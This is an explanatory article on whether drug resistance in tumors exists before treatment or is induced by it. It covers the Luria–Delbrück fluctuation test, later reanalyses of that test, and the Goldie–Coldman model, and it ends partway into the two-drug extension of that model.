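# Pre-existing versus therapy-induced resistance in tumor cell populations

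## What "pre-existing" and "therapy-induced" resistance mean

Pre-existing and therapy-induced resistance are two explanations for why a tumor that shrinks under a drug, sometimes almost to nothing, grows back while the patient is still taking it. Resistance is pre-existing if some of the tumor's cells could already withstand the drug when treatment began, so the drug only removed their competitors. It is therapy-induced if it would not have arisen, or would have arisen more rarely, without the treatment. Biologists debated the same two explanations for resistance in bacteria before chemotherapy existed, and cancer researchers adopted much of their reasoning.

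### A tumor as an evolving population

A tumor is a population of dividing cells descended from one founder. At each division, a cell copies its roughly six billion base pairs of DNA, and its descendants inherit any copying errors (mutations). Beerenwinkel, Schwarz and colleagues (2014), in *Cancer Evolution*, put the normal human rate at one error per ten billion base pairs per division. That comes to roughly 0.6 new mutations per division, and many cancers have a higher rate. A tumor needs at least a billion divisions to reach a billion cells, so by then its cells have made hundreds of millions of errors. Each error marks a clone, meaning all the cells descended from the one in which the error occurred.

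Most mutations make no difference to the cell, but whether one matters depends on the cell's surroundings. A change in a drug's target protein may be of no use for years, then help the cell survive once treatment starts. Epigenetic states, such as chemical marks that keep a gene switched on or off without changing its DNA sequence, reverse more easily than mutations do. But *A Systematic Review of Evidence for the Cost of Therapeutic Resistance* (2025) points out that they can also be heritable, so natural selection can act on them.

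Selection can make a tumor resistant without changing any individual cell. Suppose a tumor has a billion cells, a thousand of them resistant, and a drug kills nearly all the others. The tumor disappears from the scan, but the thousand resistant cells need only twenty doublings to make a billion again. If they double every 18 days, the tumor is back to full size in about a year. Now suppose that no cell was resistant at the first dose, but one became resistant two months later. That cell needs thirty doublings to make a billion, and if its descendants double every ten days, the tumor also returns about a year after the first dose. The date of relapse therefore cannot distinguish the two cases unless we know how fast the resistant cells grow.

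Tumors commonly respond to a drug for months before they start growing again. Many lung cancers depend on a mutated form of EGFR, a receptor that passes growth signals into the cell. *Liquid Biopsy in Lung Cancer* (Urtecho, Jimenez Munarriz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one large trial the EGFR inhibitor osimertinib kept these tumors from progressing for a median of 18.9 months, compared with 10.2 months for older EGFR inhibitors.

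### Resistance, tolerance and persisters

Surviving a drug and growing in it are different abilities. Bacteriologists distinguished the two in the 1940s, when Joseph Bigger found that penicillin left a few live cells in cultures it should have sterilized. He named these cells persisters and, as *Eradication of Drug-Tolerant Mycobacterium tuberculosis 2022* recounts, insisted that "persisters are not resisters". In *Definitions and guidelines for research on antibiotic persistence*, Balaban, Helaine and colleagues (2019) defined measurements that distinguish persistence from resistance, which they expect to be relevant to cancer drugs as well.

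A resistant cell replicates in the presence of the drug, and its descendants inherit the ability. The usual measure is the minimum inhibitory concentration, the lowest concentration that stops replication; a resistant strain has a higher one. A tolerant cell has the same minimum inhibitory concentration as its neighbors but takes longer to die, so the measure of tolerance is a time, for example how long the drug needs to kill 99% of the population. Persisters are a tolerant minority in a population that mostly dies fast. If they make up a fraction p, the share of the population still alive after time t is

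S(t) = (1 − p)e^(ψt) + p·e^(ψ*t),

where ψ and ψ* are the (negative) growth rates of ordinary cells and persisters under the drug. Say that ordinary cells fall by 99% a day while persisters, one cell in a thousand, fall by half. After one day about 1% of the population is alive and nearly all of it is ordinary. After three days about 0.013% is alive, and more than 99% of that is persisters. The killing curve drops steeply and then bends.

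Resistant mutants can produce a similar bend. To tell the two apart, Balaban and colleagues recommend regrowing the survivors and treating them again. Descendants of persisters die along the same curve as before, while a much larger share of the resistant mutants' descendants survives.

Cancer researchers use the word "resistance" more loosely. *Ferroptosis in cancer*, a review from October 2026, defines it as a heritable ability to survive therapeutic concentrations, with no mention of growth. Prvulović Bunović, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Residual disease as a therapy-remodeled ecosystem*, include reduced drug effects that come from a cell's environment, which its descendants need not inherit. The stricter definition works better for questions of origin, in which resistance is the heritable ability of a cell to keep growing at a dose that kills or stops most of its population. If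 a property is inherited, some cell had it first, and one can ask when that cell acquired it. Tolerance still matters because a persister that survives treatment can later have resistant descendants.

### Why "acquired" leaves the origin open

Oncologists classify resistance by what happens to the patient. Resistance is primary, or intrinsic, if the tumor never responds, and acquired if it responds and then progresses. *Clinical definition of acquired resistance* (Jackman, Pao and colleagues, 2010) gives criteria for acquired resistance to two early EGFR inhibitors, gefitinib and erlotinib. The patient must have taken one of these drugs on its own. The tumor must carry a mutation known to be associated with sensitivity, or the patient must have clearly benefited from the drug. The disease must have progressed during continuous treatment within the last 30 days, with no other systemic therapy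 between that treatment and the next drug. A doctor can check all of these criteria without knowing anything about the first resistant cell, which suits their purpose of helping trials enroll comparable patients.

Even the distinction between primary and acquired resistance has little to do with origin. Urtecho and colleagues, who note that neither definition is universally established, give the usual cutoff as about six months of benefit. Suppose the imaginary tumor already contains resistant cells at the first dose, and they double every two weeks. A thousand of them would rebuild the tumor in forty weeks, which would be classified as acquired resistance, while a million would rebuild it in twenty weeks, which would be classified as primary.

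Laboratory usage adds to the confusion. *Drug-adapted cancer cell lines as preclinical models of acquired resistance* (Michaelis, Wass and Cinatl, 2019) attributes acquired resistance to directed evolution and intrinsic resistance to mechanisms already present. *Ferroptosis in cancer* describes acquired resistance as developing during treatment, but lists the growth of pre-existing clones as one of two explanations for it.

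Resistance that meets the clinical definition of acquired may come from mutations that existed before treatment. In *The molecular evolution of acquired resistance to targeted EGFR blockade*, Diaz, Williams and colleagues (2012) tested the blood of colorectal cancer patients taking panitumumab, an antibody that blocks EGFR. They looked for mutations in KRAS, a gene whose protein relays the growth signal from EGFR and, when mutated, can keep the signal going without it. Of 24 patients whose tumors had started with normal KRAS, 9 developed detectable mutations, generally five to six months into treatment. This is acquired resistance by the clinical definition, but the team's mathematical modelling indicated that the mutations were already present in expanded subclones before the first dose. Nobody observed the mutant cells before treatment, so their earlier presence is an inference from the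 model.

### When it arose and what caused it

Greene, Gevertz and Sontag (2019), in *Mathematical Approach to Differentiate Spontaneous and Induced Evolution to Drug Resistance*, call "acquired" an umbrella term and take it apart with a simple model. Sensitive cells turn resistant at the rate

(ε + αu)S,

where S is the number of sensitive cells, u is the dose that reaches them, ε is the rate of change by chance and α is the drug's power to induce resistance. Before treatment u is zero, so every new resistant cell comes from ε. Once treatment begins, both terms contribute. The killing of sensitive cells is a separate term in the model. It makes resistant cells a larger share of the tumor and creates none of them.

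So there are two questions, one about timing and one about cause, and they combine as follows.

| When the cell became resistant | What caused the change | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | Chance | Pre-existing resistance | A copying error, years before diagnosis, alters the protein that the drug binds |
| Before treatment | The drug | None, since the drug was not yet there | An earlier, different drug may have caused resistance that is pre-existing for the new one |
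| During treatment | Chance | Neither pre-existing nor therapy-induced | The same copying error, in a cell that goes on dividing under the drug |
| During treatment | The drug | Therapy-induced resistance | The drug damages DNA, and a faulty repair alters the protein |

Resistance mutations that arise by chance during treatment tend to be overlooked. They are not pre-existing, because they are new, and they are not therapy-induced, because they would have arisen just as often in untreated cells. The drug only gives the cells that carry them an advantage. Showing that a resistance mutation was absent at the first dose therefore establishes that it arose later, but not that the drug caused it.

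Misale, Yaeger and colleagues (2012), in *Emergence of KRAS mutations and acquired resistance to anti EGFR therapy*, faced this problem in cell culture. They grew two colorectal cancer cell lines in cetuximab, another antibody against EGFR, until resistant cells took over, then searched the untreated parent lines for the same changes. They found direct evidence of pre-existing resistance in both. About 0.2% of the cells in one parent line, Lim1215, already had one of the KRAS mutations, and about one cell in 40,000 in the other, DiFi, already had many extra copies of the KRAS gene. The team did not find another KRAS mutation from the resistant Lim1215 cells in the earliest available parent cells, even after reading that stretch of DNA more than 50,000 times.

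To find out whether resistance could also newly arise, Misale and colleagues twice regrew Lim1215 from highly diluted cells, which gave them a uniform subline with normal KRAS, and exposed it to rising doses of cetuximab. After four passages (transfers to fresh medium), a new KRAS mutation appeared. The same subline grown without the drug still tested normal. Without the drug, however, a mutant cell has no great advantage and would stay too rare to detect, so the comparison does not prove that cetuximab caused the mutation. They conclude only that resistance can come from "ongoing mutagenesis", which fits a chance event during treatment. The mutation could also have arisen earlier, while the subline was multiplying before its first dose.

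Pre-existing resistance can be too rare to detect. A test that reads 50,000 copies of a gene will usually miss a mutant present in one cell per million, though a tumor of a billion cells would contain a thousand of them. Prvulović Bunović and colleagues therefore warn against calling a state therapy-induced when it may have existed before treatment, below the detection threshold. One tumor can also pass through several rows of the table in sequence. *Dynamic mutator states in cancer*, a review from November 2026, describes cells that first survive by adapting without genetic change, which sustains a population in which new mutations can then appear.

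### The three hypotheses of 1943

The bacterial version of the problem began with viruses that attack bacteria. When such a virus is added to a cloudy culture, the liquid clears within hours as the bacteria burst. Some hours or days later, it often clouds over again with bacteria that the virus cannot infect, and it cannot infect their descendants either. Félix d'Herelle and many others believed that the virus induced this resistance by acting directly on the bacteria. André Gratia and Macfarlane Burnet held that the resistant bacteria had arisen by mutation before anyone added the virus. Burnet had come closest to proving this. He picked out colonies that looked unusual before exposure and then found them resistant, but his evidence covered only variants that looked different.

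Salvador Luria and Max Delbruck (1943) set out the possibilities more exactly in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, which offers three possible explanations for the "original variants", the individual bacteria alive just after the virus has attacked.

- Mutation to immunity (their hypothesis a): the survivors had mutated earlier and were already resistant. The virus never even attached to them.
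- Immunity of predisposed individuals (b1): the survivors had mutated earlier, but only in a way that let them live through an infection. The infection then caused a further hereditary change, which made their descendants fully resistant.
- Immunity that becomes hereditary after infection (b2): the survivors were ordinary bacteria that lived by luck, because of their size or age, say, or the spot where the virus hit. Having survived, they passed immunity on.

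In the table, hypothesis a corresponds to pre-existing resistance and b2 to therapy-induced resistance. Hypothesis b1 has elements of both, because the predisposition is inherited before the attack, but the attack completes the change. The equivalent in a tumor is a predisposed cell, which is not yet resistant but is more likely than others to survive and become resistant.

Retesting the survivors cannot distinguish these accounts, because their offspring are resistant under all three. Luria and Delbruck therefore tested whether survivors were related. The survivors in a culture should belong to a few clones if the decisive event was an earlier mutation (a or b1), but should be a random sample of the whole population if it was luck at the moment of attack (b2). Their experiment compared the numbers of survivors in many parallel cultures, and the results clearly supported clones. However,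 the counts do not separate a from b1. Luria and Delbruck admitted that b1 remained conceivable, though they thought Burnet's colonies made it less likely. They also limited their proof to "our case" and suspected something more complicated where resistant cultures took several days to appear.

This scheme leaves out chance mutation during exposure. The omission mattered little in the experiment, because the virus killed so fast that only bacteria already in the middle of dividing sometimes managed to finish. Tumor cells may keep dividing under a drug for months, which gives them more opportunity to mutate during exposure. Cancer researchers nevertheless adopted the 1943 reasoning. In the 1950s Lloyd Law treated mouse leukemia cells with folic acid analogs, an early class of chemotherapy, and he also explained the cells' resistance by mutation and selection, as Keating, Cambrosio and colleagues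 (2013) describe in *Therapy's Shadow*.

### Cases at the edge of the definitions

A cell may keep growing at a dose that stops most of its neighbors but die at four times that dose. Because it is resistant at one dose and sensitive at the other, a claim of resistance must name the dose. The dose also affects whether resistance counts as pre-existing. In one protocol, Misale and colleagues raised the cetuximab concentration on DiFi cells from 3.5 to 35 to 350 nanomolar over a year. A cell with a slight inherited advantage at 3.5 nanomolar could found a clone in which a later mutation allows growth at 350. The clone's low-dose resistance would then be pre-existing, while its high-dose resistance would have arisen during treatment.

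A state that lasts five divisions and then fades is harder to classify. If the cells survive the drug without growing, they are tolerant. If they multiply in it, one cell becomes 32 that share the ability, and they meet the definition of resistance while the state lasts, because the definition sets no minimum on how long the inheritance must last. *Plasticity, signaling, and metabolic rewiring in melanoma persister cells* (2026) describes a similar case, "expanded persisters", which appear after weeks or months of treatment and multiply under the drug, yet become sensitive again after a long period of growth without it. *Targeting tumor transition windows* (2026) places tolerance and stable resistance on a continuum for such reasons. It is therefore sensible to report how long the state lasts. Thirty-two cells are too few to make a relapse, so a state this brief can rebuild a tumor only if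 something renews it or a more lasting change replaces it. If the drug renews the state, the resistance that brings the tumor back is therapy-induced, even if the first cell entered that state by chance.

Finally, a mutation that occurs an hour after the first dose is not pre-existing, although its clone will be almost the same size as one founded just before the dose, and no practical test could tell them apart. Strictly, a pre-existing mutation is one that occurs before the drug reaches the cell. Whether the later mutation is therapy-induced depends on whether the drug raised the rate of such mutations, which is a property of a population of cells rather than of one cell. If cells become resistant once per ten million divisions without the drug and three times per ten million with it, two-thirds of the resistant cells that arise during treatment exist because of the drug. Usually, nothing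 about an individual cell shows whether it is one of them.

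## How the fluctuation test dates resistance

The fluctuation test infers when resistance arose from how much the number of resistant cells varies between parallel cultures. A resistant cell doesn't show when it became resistant, but a cell that mutates early has more time to multiply before the killing agent arrives, so it leaves more resistant descendants than one that mutates late. Luria described the idea in a letter to Delbruck dated January 20, 1943, which *Origins of the Luria–Delbruck Experiment* quotes. His idea was to compare ten samples of one bacterial culture with samples of ten different cultures. If the resistant bacteria had arisen during growth, the counts from the different cultures should fluctuate much more than those from the single culture.

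### Why the spread depends on timing

The experimenter starts many cultures, each from so few cells that probably none is resistant. If none is, any resistant cell found at the end must have descended from a sensitive cell in the same culture. The cultures grow to the same size without the killing agent. The experimenter then exposes them all to the agent and counts the survivors by the colonies they form.

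If cells become resistant only on exposure, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, regardless of whether its relatives survive. The number of survivors per culture then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean. In cultures that average 25 survivors, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is therefore 5, and nearly all counts fall between 10 and 40.

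If cells mutate at random while the cultures grow, the number of resistant cells varies much more between cultures. A mutation in the last round of division leaves one resistant cell, while a mutation ten rounds earlier leaves 1,024, because the mutant's descendants inherit the resistance and keep dividing. Most cultures have only late mutations or none, but a few have a jackpot, a very large number of resistant cells from one early mutation.

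A small example shows the size of the effect. Each of 1,000 cultures grows from one cell through three doublings, and every new cell has a one-in-a-thousand chance of mutating.

| Round of division | New cells in all cultures | Expected mutations | Resistant cells each mutation leaves | Resistant cells in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

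The 1,000 cultures contain 24 resistant cells, in about 14 of the cultures, so the mean is 0.024 per culture. Because the mean is so small, the variance is almost the same as the average of the squared counts. Two cultures have 4 resistant cells, four have 2 and eight have 1, so this average is (2 × 16 + 4 × 4 + 8 × 1)/1,000, or 0.056. The variance is therefore about 2.3 times the mean. If 24 of the 8,000 final cells had instead survived exposure by chance, nearly all of them would have been in different cultures. The average of the squared counts would then also be about 0.024, and the ratio of variance to mean about 1.

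In the table, every round adds the same number of resistant cells. Early mutations are rarer, but their clones are larger by exactly the same factor. The variance depends on the square of the clone size, so each round adds twice as much to it as the round after. Baake (2007), in *The Luria-Delbrück experiment*, derives the general result. After g doublings from one cell, with rare mutation,

variance / mean ≈ (2^g − 1)/g.

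For three doublings this gives 7/3, the 2.3 of the example. For twenty doublings it gives about 52,000.

Baake also explains why no real experiment comes near 52,000. About half of the theoretical variance comes from mutations in the first round, when a culture has only two cells. If one new cell in a hundred million mutates, one would need fifty million cultures to expect a single mutation that early. Luria and Delbruck compared this to a fair slot machine, on which a limited number of plays will probably return much less than the player puts in but will occasionally return far more. They corrected for it by excluding from their predictions the early period in which they expected at most one mutation across all the cultures. This makes the predicted variance much smaller than the formula gives, but still far above the mean.

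### The counts of 1943

The bacteria were *Escherichia coli* strain B, and the killing agent was a virus now called T1. Luria started each culture with 50 to 500 bacteria. In the experiment with the most complete counts, about one bacterium in eight million was resistant by the end of growth, so a few hundred starting bacteria would almost never have included a resistant one. He grew the cultures to saturation, spread virus over a plate of nutrient jelly, and a few minutes later spread the bacteria on top. Resistant colonies appeared within a day.

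The method works only if the plating itself does not cause the variation in the counts. As a control, Luria took ten samples from a single culture and plated each separately. The mean was 16.7 resistant colonies and the variance was 15, about what a Poisson distribution predicts. Two repeats gave a mean of 51.4 with a variance of 27, and a mean of 3.3 with a variance of 3.8.

Samples from separate cultures gave very different results. In one experiment with nine cultures, the mean colony count was 26.8 and the variance was 1,217, even after Luria and Delbruck had subtracted the variance due to sampling. One culture gave 125 colonies, and the other eight gave between 3 and 27. A small set of cultures may not include a jackpot culture like that one. Another experiment, with eight cultures, had a mean of 23.8 and a variance of only 84. This variance is still three and a half times the mean,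 but on its own it would be much weaker evidence. Across all the experiments, the variance ranged from about 4 to 620 times the mean.

Experiment 23, one of the two largest, is the most informative because Luria plated each entire culture rather than a sample. Its 87 cultures averaged 28.6 resistant bacteria each. The right-hand column below shows how many cultures would fall into each range if the counts followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

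| Resistant bacteria in the culture | Cultures observed | Cultures expected from chance survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 1–10 | 34 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 5 |
| 21–50 | 7 | 82 |
| 51–100 | 5 | 0 |
| 101–500 | 6 | 0 |

If the bacteria had survived by chance, 82 of the 87 cultures would have fallen in a range that actually contained only seven. The six largest cultures contained at least 40% of all the resistant bacteria in the experiment.

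In all but one of the experiments, the counts varied even more than the mutation hypothesis predicted. For Experiment 23, the corrected theory predicted a standard deviation 1.5 times the mean, but the observed ratio was 2.8. Luria and Delbruck suggested that mutations may be more frequent in fast-growing bacteria than in crowded ones, which would favor early mutations and large clones. They also pointed out that their correction allows for one early mutation in the whole set, and that such a mutation greatly raises the variance when it occurs.

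### Calculating the mutation rate from empty cultures

The number of resistant cells in a culture is a poor guide to how many mutations produced them, since a hundred resistant cells may come from one mutation or from twenty. A culture with no resistant cells is easier to interpret because it had no resistance mutations. Luria and Delbruck used such cultures to estimate the mutation rate.

They wrote a for the chance that a bacterium mutates per unit of time, and chose the unit so that a growing population gains N bacteria per unit of time when it has N. In any short interval, the number of new mutations is then a times the number of new bacteria. Over the whole period of growth, from N0 bacteria to N, the average number of mutations per culture is

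m = a(N − N0).

Mutations in different cells are independent, so the number of mutations per culture does follow a Poisson distribution, although the number of resistant cells does not. The share of cultures with no mutation is therefore

p0 = e^(−m).

In Experiment 23, 29 of 87 cultures had no resistant bacteria, so p0 is one third and m is ln 3, or 1.10 mutations per culture. Each culture grew from a few hundred bacteria, a negligible number here, to a final count, N, of 2.4 × 10^8. Dividing m by N gives about 4.6 × 10^−9 mutations per bacterium per unit of time, where one unit is the average division time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 division times. Multiplying by ln 2 gives the rate per division cycle, 3.2 × 10^−9, or about one mutation in 300 million. Many later researchers leave out this last step, and that difference alone can change published rates by about 40%.

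m also predicts how many cultures should have exactly one resistant bacterium. This requires one mutation in the last round of division and none before. About half of all the cells a culture ever produces appear in that round, so about half of the mutations occur then. The expected share is e^(−m) × m/2, or 0.18, which comes to 16 of the 87 cultures, and Luria found 17. The match is also evidence that a mutant is resistant as soon as it arises. If resistance took a generation or two to develop, cultures with a single resistant bacterium would be rare.

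Luria and Delbruck also estimated the mutation rate from the average number of resistant bacteria, corrected for the missing early mutations. This gave 2.4 × 10^−8 per unit of time for Experiment 23, five times the figure from the empty cultures. They attributed the difference to the excess of very large clones, which raise the average but do not affect the number of empty cultures. The estimates from averages were fairly consistent with one another, ranging from 1.1 to 4.1 × 10^−8 over ten experiments. Bacteria divided every 19 minutes in broth and every 35 minutes in a synthetic medium, but their mutation rates did not differ significantly when time was measured in divisions. In a culture that had stopped growing, the share of resistant bacteria stayed constant for several days. Both results would be expected if mutations accompany growth.

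Researchers still use the formula for empty cultures, but what it measures depends on how they set up the cultures. *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages* (2025) describes dividing a bacterial culture among 90 small wells, adding virus and counting the wells that stayed clear. If 45 wells stay clear, each well contained an average of ln 2, or 0.69, resistant bacteria. With about 100,000 bacteria per well, that is seven resistant bacteria per million. The wells all hold samples of one culture, as in Luria's control, so the result is the share of resistant bacteria in that culture rather than a rate of mutation per division. It cannot show when the bacteria became resistant, because that requires cultures that grow separately before exposure.

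### Predisposition, mutagens and the question of cause

Jackpots are evidence that an ancestor of the survivors passed on something heritable before exposure. As with hypotheses a and b1 of 1943, the counts cannot show whether it was full resistance or only a predisposition. A predisposition that cells do not inherit would instead give a Poisson distribution, as Baake notes. In intermediate cases, an inherited state that fades after a few divisions can produce small groups of related survivors but not groups of a thousand, so group size gives some idea of how long the state lasts. Researchers later applied this reasoning to melanoma cells.

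The choice of bacterium also mattered. A bacterial defense called CRISPR stores pieces of a virus's DNA after an infection, which lets the cell and its descendants recognize that virus later. The virus therefore induces heritable resistance. According to Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, about half of bacteria are thought to have a CRISPR system, but the strain Luria used had no working one. They argue that the results would have been less clear with a different strain.

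Knowing when a mutation arose also does not establish what caused it. If ultraviolet light struck the cultures while they were growing, it would raise the number of mutations, and the counts would still contain jackpots. The test would correctly show that the mutations came before the virus, but not that they occurred without outside influence. Baake also considers a killing agent that is itself a strong mutagen. Mutations would then appear in a burst at the moment of exposure, and the counts would come close to a Poisson distribution. One might conclude that the agent had directed cells toward resistance, when it had damaged DNA at random and a few cells had happened to benefit. T1 is not mutagenic, so this did not affect the 1943 experiments. Some chemotherapy drugs are mutagenic, so applying the test to them could lead to this mistake.

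### Whether both mechanisms could have been at work

Luria and Delbrück compared two pure cases, in which resistance arose either entirely during growth or entirely on exposure. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, added a third, in which some resistant bacteria arose each way. They reanalyzed the two largest experiments, 22 and 23, because the others had too few cultures to distinguish the three cases.

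They simulated the experiment under each set of assumptions. Each simulated culture started from about 135 bacteria, which all divided together 21 times. Each new cell had a chance of mutating, and each cell still sensitive at the end had a separate chance of becoming resistant on exposure. They tried 41 values for each of the two chances, in every combination, and ran 30 million cultures per combination. They calculated how probable the real counts were under each combination.

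A model with two adjustable rates always fits at least as well as a model with only one of them, since either rate can be set to zero. To compare the models fairly, Holmes and colleagues used Bayesian model selection, which averages each model's fit over all the rates that seemed plausible beforehand. A flexible model loses support if it fits well for only a small part of that range.

Experiment 22, which had 100 cultures, effectively ruled out resistance arising purely on exposure, with odds of about 1 to 10^106 relative to the mixture. Pure mutation during growth was favored over the mixture by only 2.8 to 1, or 2.0 to 1 under a different assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. These odds are too weak to rule out the mixture.

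At the mixture's best-fitting values, an average culture had about one mutation during growth, while only about one culture in nine had a bacterium that became resistant on exposure. Luria plated a quarter of each culture in this experiment, so induced resistance would account for about three of the roughly 1,000 colonies he counted. Three extra colonies spread over a hundred plates would be almost impossible to notice. The reanalysis is therefore no evidence that the virus induced resistance, but it does show that a fluctuation test can miss a small induced contribution when jackpots supply nearly all of the survivors.

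None of the three models fit Experiment 23. The best fit was pure mutation during growth, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations of that model produced a set of counts as improbable as the real one, because the real experiment had too many cultures with very high survivor counts. Holmes and colleagues suspect contamination or a process missing from the models. Induced resistance would not explain the hundreds of survivors in a few cultures, because it would add a few survivors to many cultures.

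### Respreading, and mutation after exposure

In 1949 Howard Newcombe investigated the same question by spreading bacteria on plates and letting them grow for a few hours, so that each became a small clump of related cells. He then respread the bacteria on some plates but not others before adding virus. If the virus induces resistance, respreading should make no difference, because the number of bacteria exposed is the same. If a clump already contains fifty resistant cells, they will form one colony when left in place but up to fifty when scattered. The respread plates had as many as 50 times more colonies. Like the fluctuation test, the experiment shows that the survivors were related, but researchers can read the result directly from the plates without assuming a particular distribution.

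Both experiments relied on a virus that left sensitive cells almost no time to mutate after exposure. In 1988 John Cairns and his colleagues studied a milder kind of selection. They took *E. coli* that could not digest lactose and gave them lactose as their only energy source. The bacteria starved but did not die, and over the following days more lactose-digesting mutants appeared than the team expected from random mutation. Cairns proposed that the bacteria might direct mutations toward the genes they needed.

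Researchers disputed the proposal for years. Some argued that the mutants came from cells with extra copies of a barely working lactose gene, which let the cells grow a little and gave them more chances to mutate. Others found that this could not account for the earliest mutants. *What is mutation?* (2019) attributes the results to stress-induced mutagenesis, in which a starving cell's stress responses raise its mutation rate. A higher rate produces more harmful mutations as well as more useful ones, so this explanation does not require a mechanism that picks out useful mutations in advance.

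Cairns's experiment is in one respect the closer comparison for cancer, because tumor cells can also mutate during exposure. These mutations would add survivors to every culture more or less at random, on top of any clones that existed before exposure. A count taken only at the end would combine both kinds of survivors. *A modified fluctuation-test framework characterizes the population dynamics and mutation rate* therefore separates colonies that appear early in treatment from those that appear later, in an experiment on colorectal cancer cells.

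### The first tests on tumor cells

Lloyd Law is usually credited with first applying the test to cancer, in a short 1952 paper on mouse leukemia and folic acid analogs. In *Resistance in Leukemic Cells to an Adenine Antagonist, 6-Mercaptopurine*, Law (1953) cited that paper for the view that the drug acts "merely as a selective agent".

The 1953 experiments show why a separate test of timing was needed. Law injected 800,000 leukemia cells into each mouse, treated the mouse daily with 6-mercaptopurine, and then moved cells from the resulting tumor into another treated mouse, continuing for 39 transfers. Mice with the original leukemia lived for an average of 7.9 days untreated and 14.8 days on the drug. Mice with the new line lived for 9.9 days untreated and 10.0 days on the drug, so the cells were completely resistant by this measure. They also grew equally well with and without the drug.

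This showed that the resistance was heritable, but not when it had arisen. Each transfer moved 800,000 cells, so a resistant cell already present in the first mouse could have been carried along and enriched each time. The drug could also have induced the change in the third mouse or the fifth, with the same result. A fluctuation test starts each culture from so few cells that it rules out carried-over resistant cells, then compares the cultures to test whether the drug induced the resistance.

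Keating and colleagues write that by the 1960s, chemotherapy researchers attributed failed treatment either to cancer cells that the drug had not eliminated or to the emergence of resistant clones.

*P-glycoprotein expression in Ehrlich ascites tumour cells* (1998) reports a fluctuation test on 13 populations of a mouse tumor line. Each population grew from 2,000 cells through 11 generations and was then exposed to daunorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, at a dose that killed all but about one cell in 100,000. The variance in the number of surviving colonies was 14 times the mean, which the researchers took as evidence that resistance arose by spontaneous mutation during growth, before exposure to the drug.

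They also used the largest colony count to limit when resistance could have arisen. A resistant cell among the original 2,000 would have left 2,048 descendants after 11 generations, but the largest count in any population was 87 colonies. Growing a clone of that size takes between six and seven doublings, so they concluded that resistance arose after at least five generations of growth.

The calculation assumes that resistant cells divide as fast as their neighbors and that every one of them forms a colony. Luria and Delbruck had good evidence for the first assumption in their 1943 bacteria, because they had measured growth rates in resistant and sensitive strains and found no difference. In tumor cells, either assumption can fail. If only one resistant cell in ten formed a colony, 87 colonies would represent 870 cells, which is nearly ten doublings, and the mutation would have occurred soon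 after the first division. The same source cites a 1988 review by Kendal and Frost, who considered the method appropriate for animal cells but reliable only for qualitative conclusions. A variance 14 times the mean is thus good evidence that the survivors were related, but the date of the mutation is much less certain.

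## The Goldie–Coldman model of tumor size and resistance

The Goldie–Coldman model relates the size of a tumor to the chance that it contains no drug-resistant cell, and therefore to the chance that a drug can cure it. James Goldie and Andrew Coldman, an oncologist and a statistician in Vancouver, published it in 1979. Luria and Delbruck had used the same formula to estimate a mutation rate from bacterial cultures with no resistant cells. Goldie and Coldman applied it to tumors, assuming a mutation rate and predicting how many patients a drug could cure.

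### Premises and formula

The model has four premises.

- The tumor grows from one cell, which is sensitive to the drug.
- Each time a sensitive cell divides, there is a fixed chance u that one of the two daughters is resistant. The drug does not affect this chance, and all descendants of a resistant cell are resistant.
- No cell dies before treatment.
- The drug kills every sensitive cell and no resistant cell, so it cures the patient only if the tumor contains no resistant cell.

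Every division adds one cell, so a tumor that has grown from one cell to N has gone through N − 1 divisions. Each division has a chance 1 − u of producing no resistant cell, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − u)^(N−1). When u is small, 1 − u is almost equal to e^(−u), so the chance of cure is

P ≈ e^(−u(N−1)).

The second premise excludes therapy-induced resistance. Coldman and Goldie supported this premise in *A Stochastic Model for the Origin and Treatment of Tumors* (1986) with laboratory experiments and Law's work on mouse leukemia, but acknowledged that no such evidence existed for human tumors. They called the resistance "acquired", a term that here includes resistance that arose years before treatment.

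The fourth premise limits the drugs to which the formula applies. Coldman and Goldie point out that a drug with a strong effect on resistant cells may cure the patient even when such cells are present. A drug that cannot shrink the sensitive population will fail whether or not any cell is resistant.

### From curable to incurable in six doublings

Suppose u is one in a million. A tumor of 100,000 cells then has a 90% chance of containing no resistant cell. At a million cells the chance is 37%, and at ten million it is about 0.005%. Each doubling of the number of cells squares this probability, so it drops from 95% to 5% as the tumor grows from about 51,000 cells to 3 million, slightly less than six doublings.

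Zandvliet and Teske (2015), in *Mechanisms of Drug Resistance in Veterinary Oncology*, equate a million cells with one cubic millimeter, so the chance that a tumor has no resistant cells falls nearly to zero by about three cubic millimeters, a size no scan would detect. A one-gram tumor has roughly a billion cells, which Pearlman placed at 30 doublings and one milliliter in a growth chart from the early 1970s. At this size the model predicts about a thousand separate mutations to resistance, and the chance of none is e^(−1000). Treating a one-gram tumor a month earlier would make no practical difference to the chance of cure with that drug.

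The chance of cure depends on u and on which cells N includes. If resistance arises once per billion divisions, the one-gram tumor still has a 37% chance of cure. In their 1986 version, Coldman and Goldie counted only stem cells, because other cells die out after a limited number of divisions. If one cell in a hundred is a stem cell, N for the one-gram tumor is ten million instead of a billion. With u at one in a hundred million, counting only stem cells raises the chance of cure from 0.005% to 90%.

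Early treatment therefore matters most for tumors with about 1/u cells. Few tumors are that small at diagnosis, but deposits remaining elsewhere in the body after surgery may be. According to Keating and colleagues, the model gave a reason to remove as much tumor as possible and to shorten the wait between surgery and chemotherapy. This reasoning assumes that each deposit started from a sensitive cell, because a deposit that started from a resistant cell is resistant throughout, whatever its size.

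### Two drugs and four kinds of cell

With two drugs, T1 and T2, the model has four kinds of cell: sensitive to both (R0), resistant only to T1 (R1), resistant only to T2 (R2), and resistant to both (R3). Each additional drug doubles the number, so n drugs require 2^n kinds (Badri and Leder, 2016, *Optimal treatment and stochastic modeling of heterogeneous tumors*).

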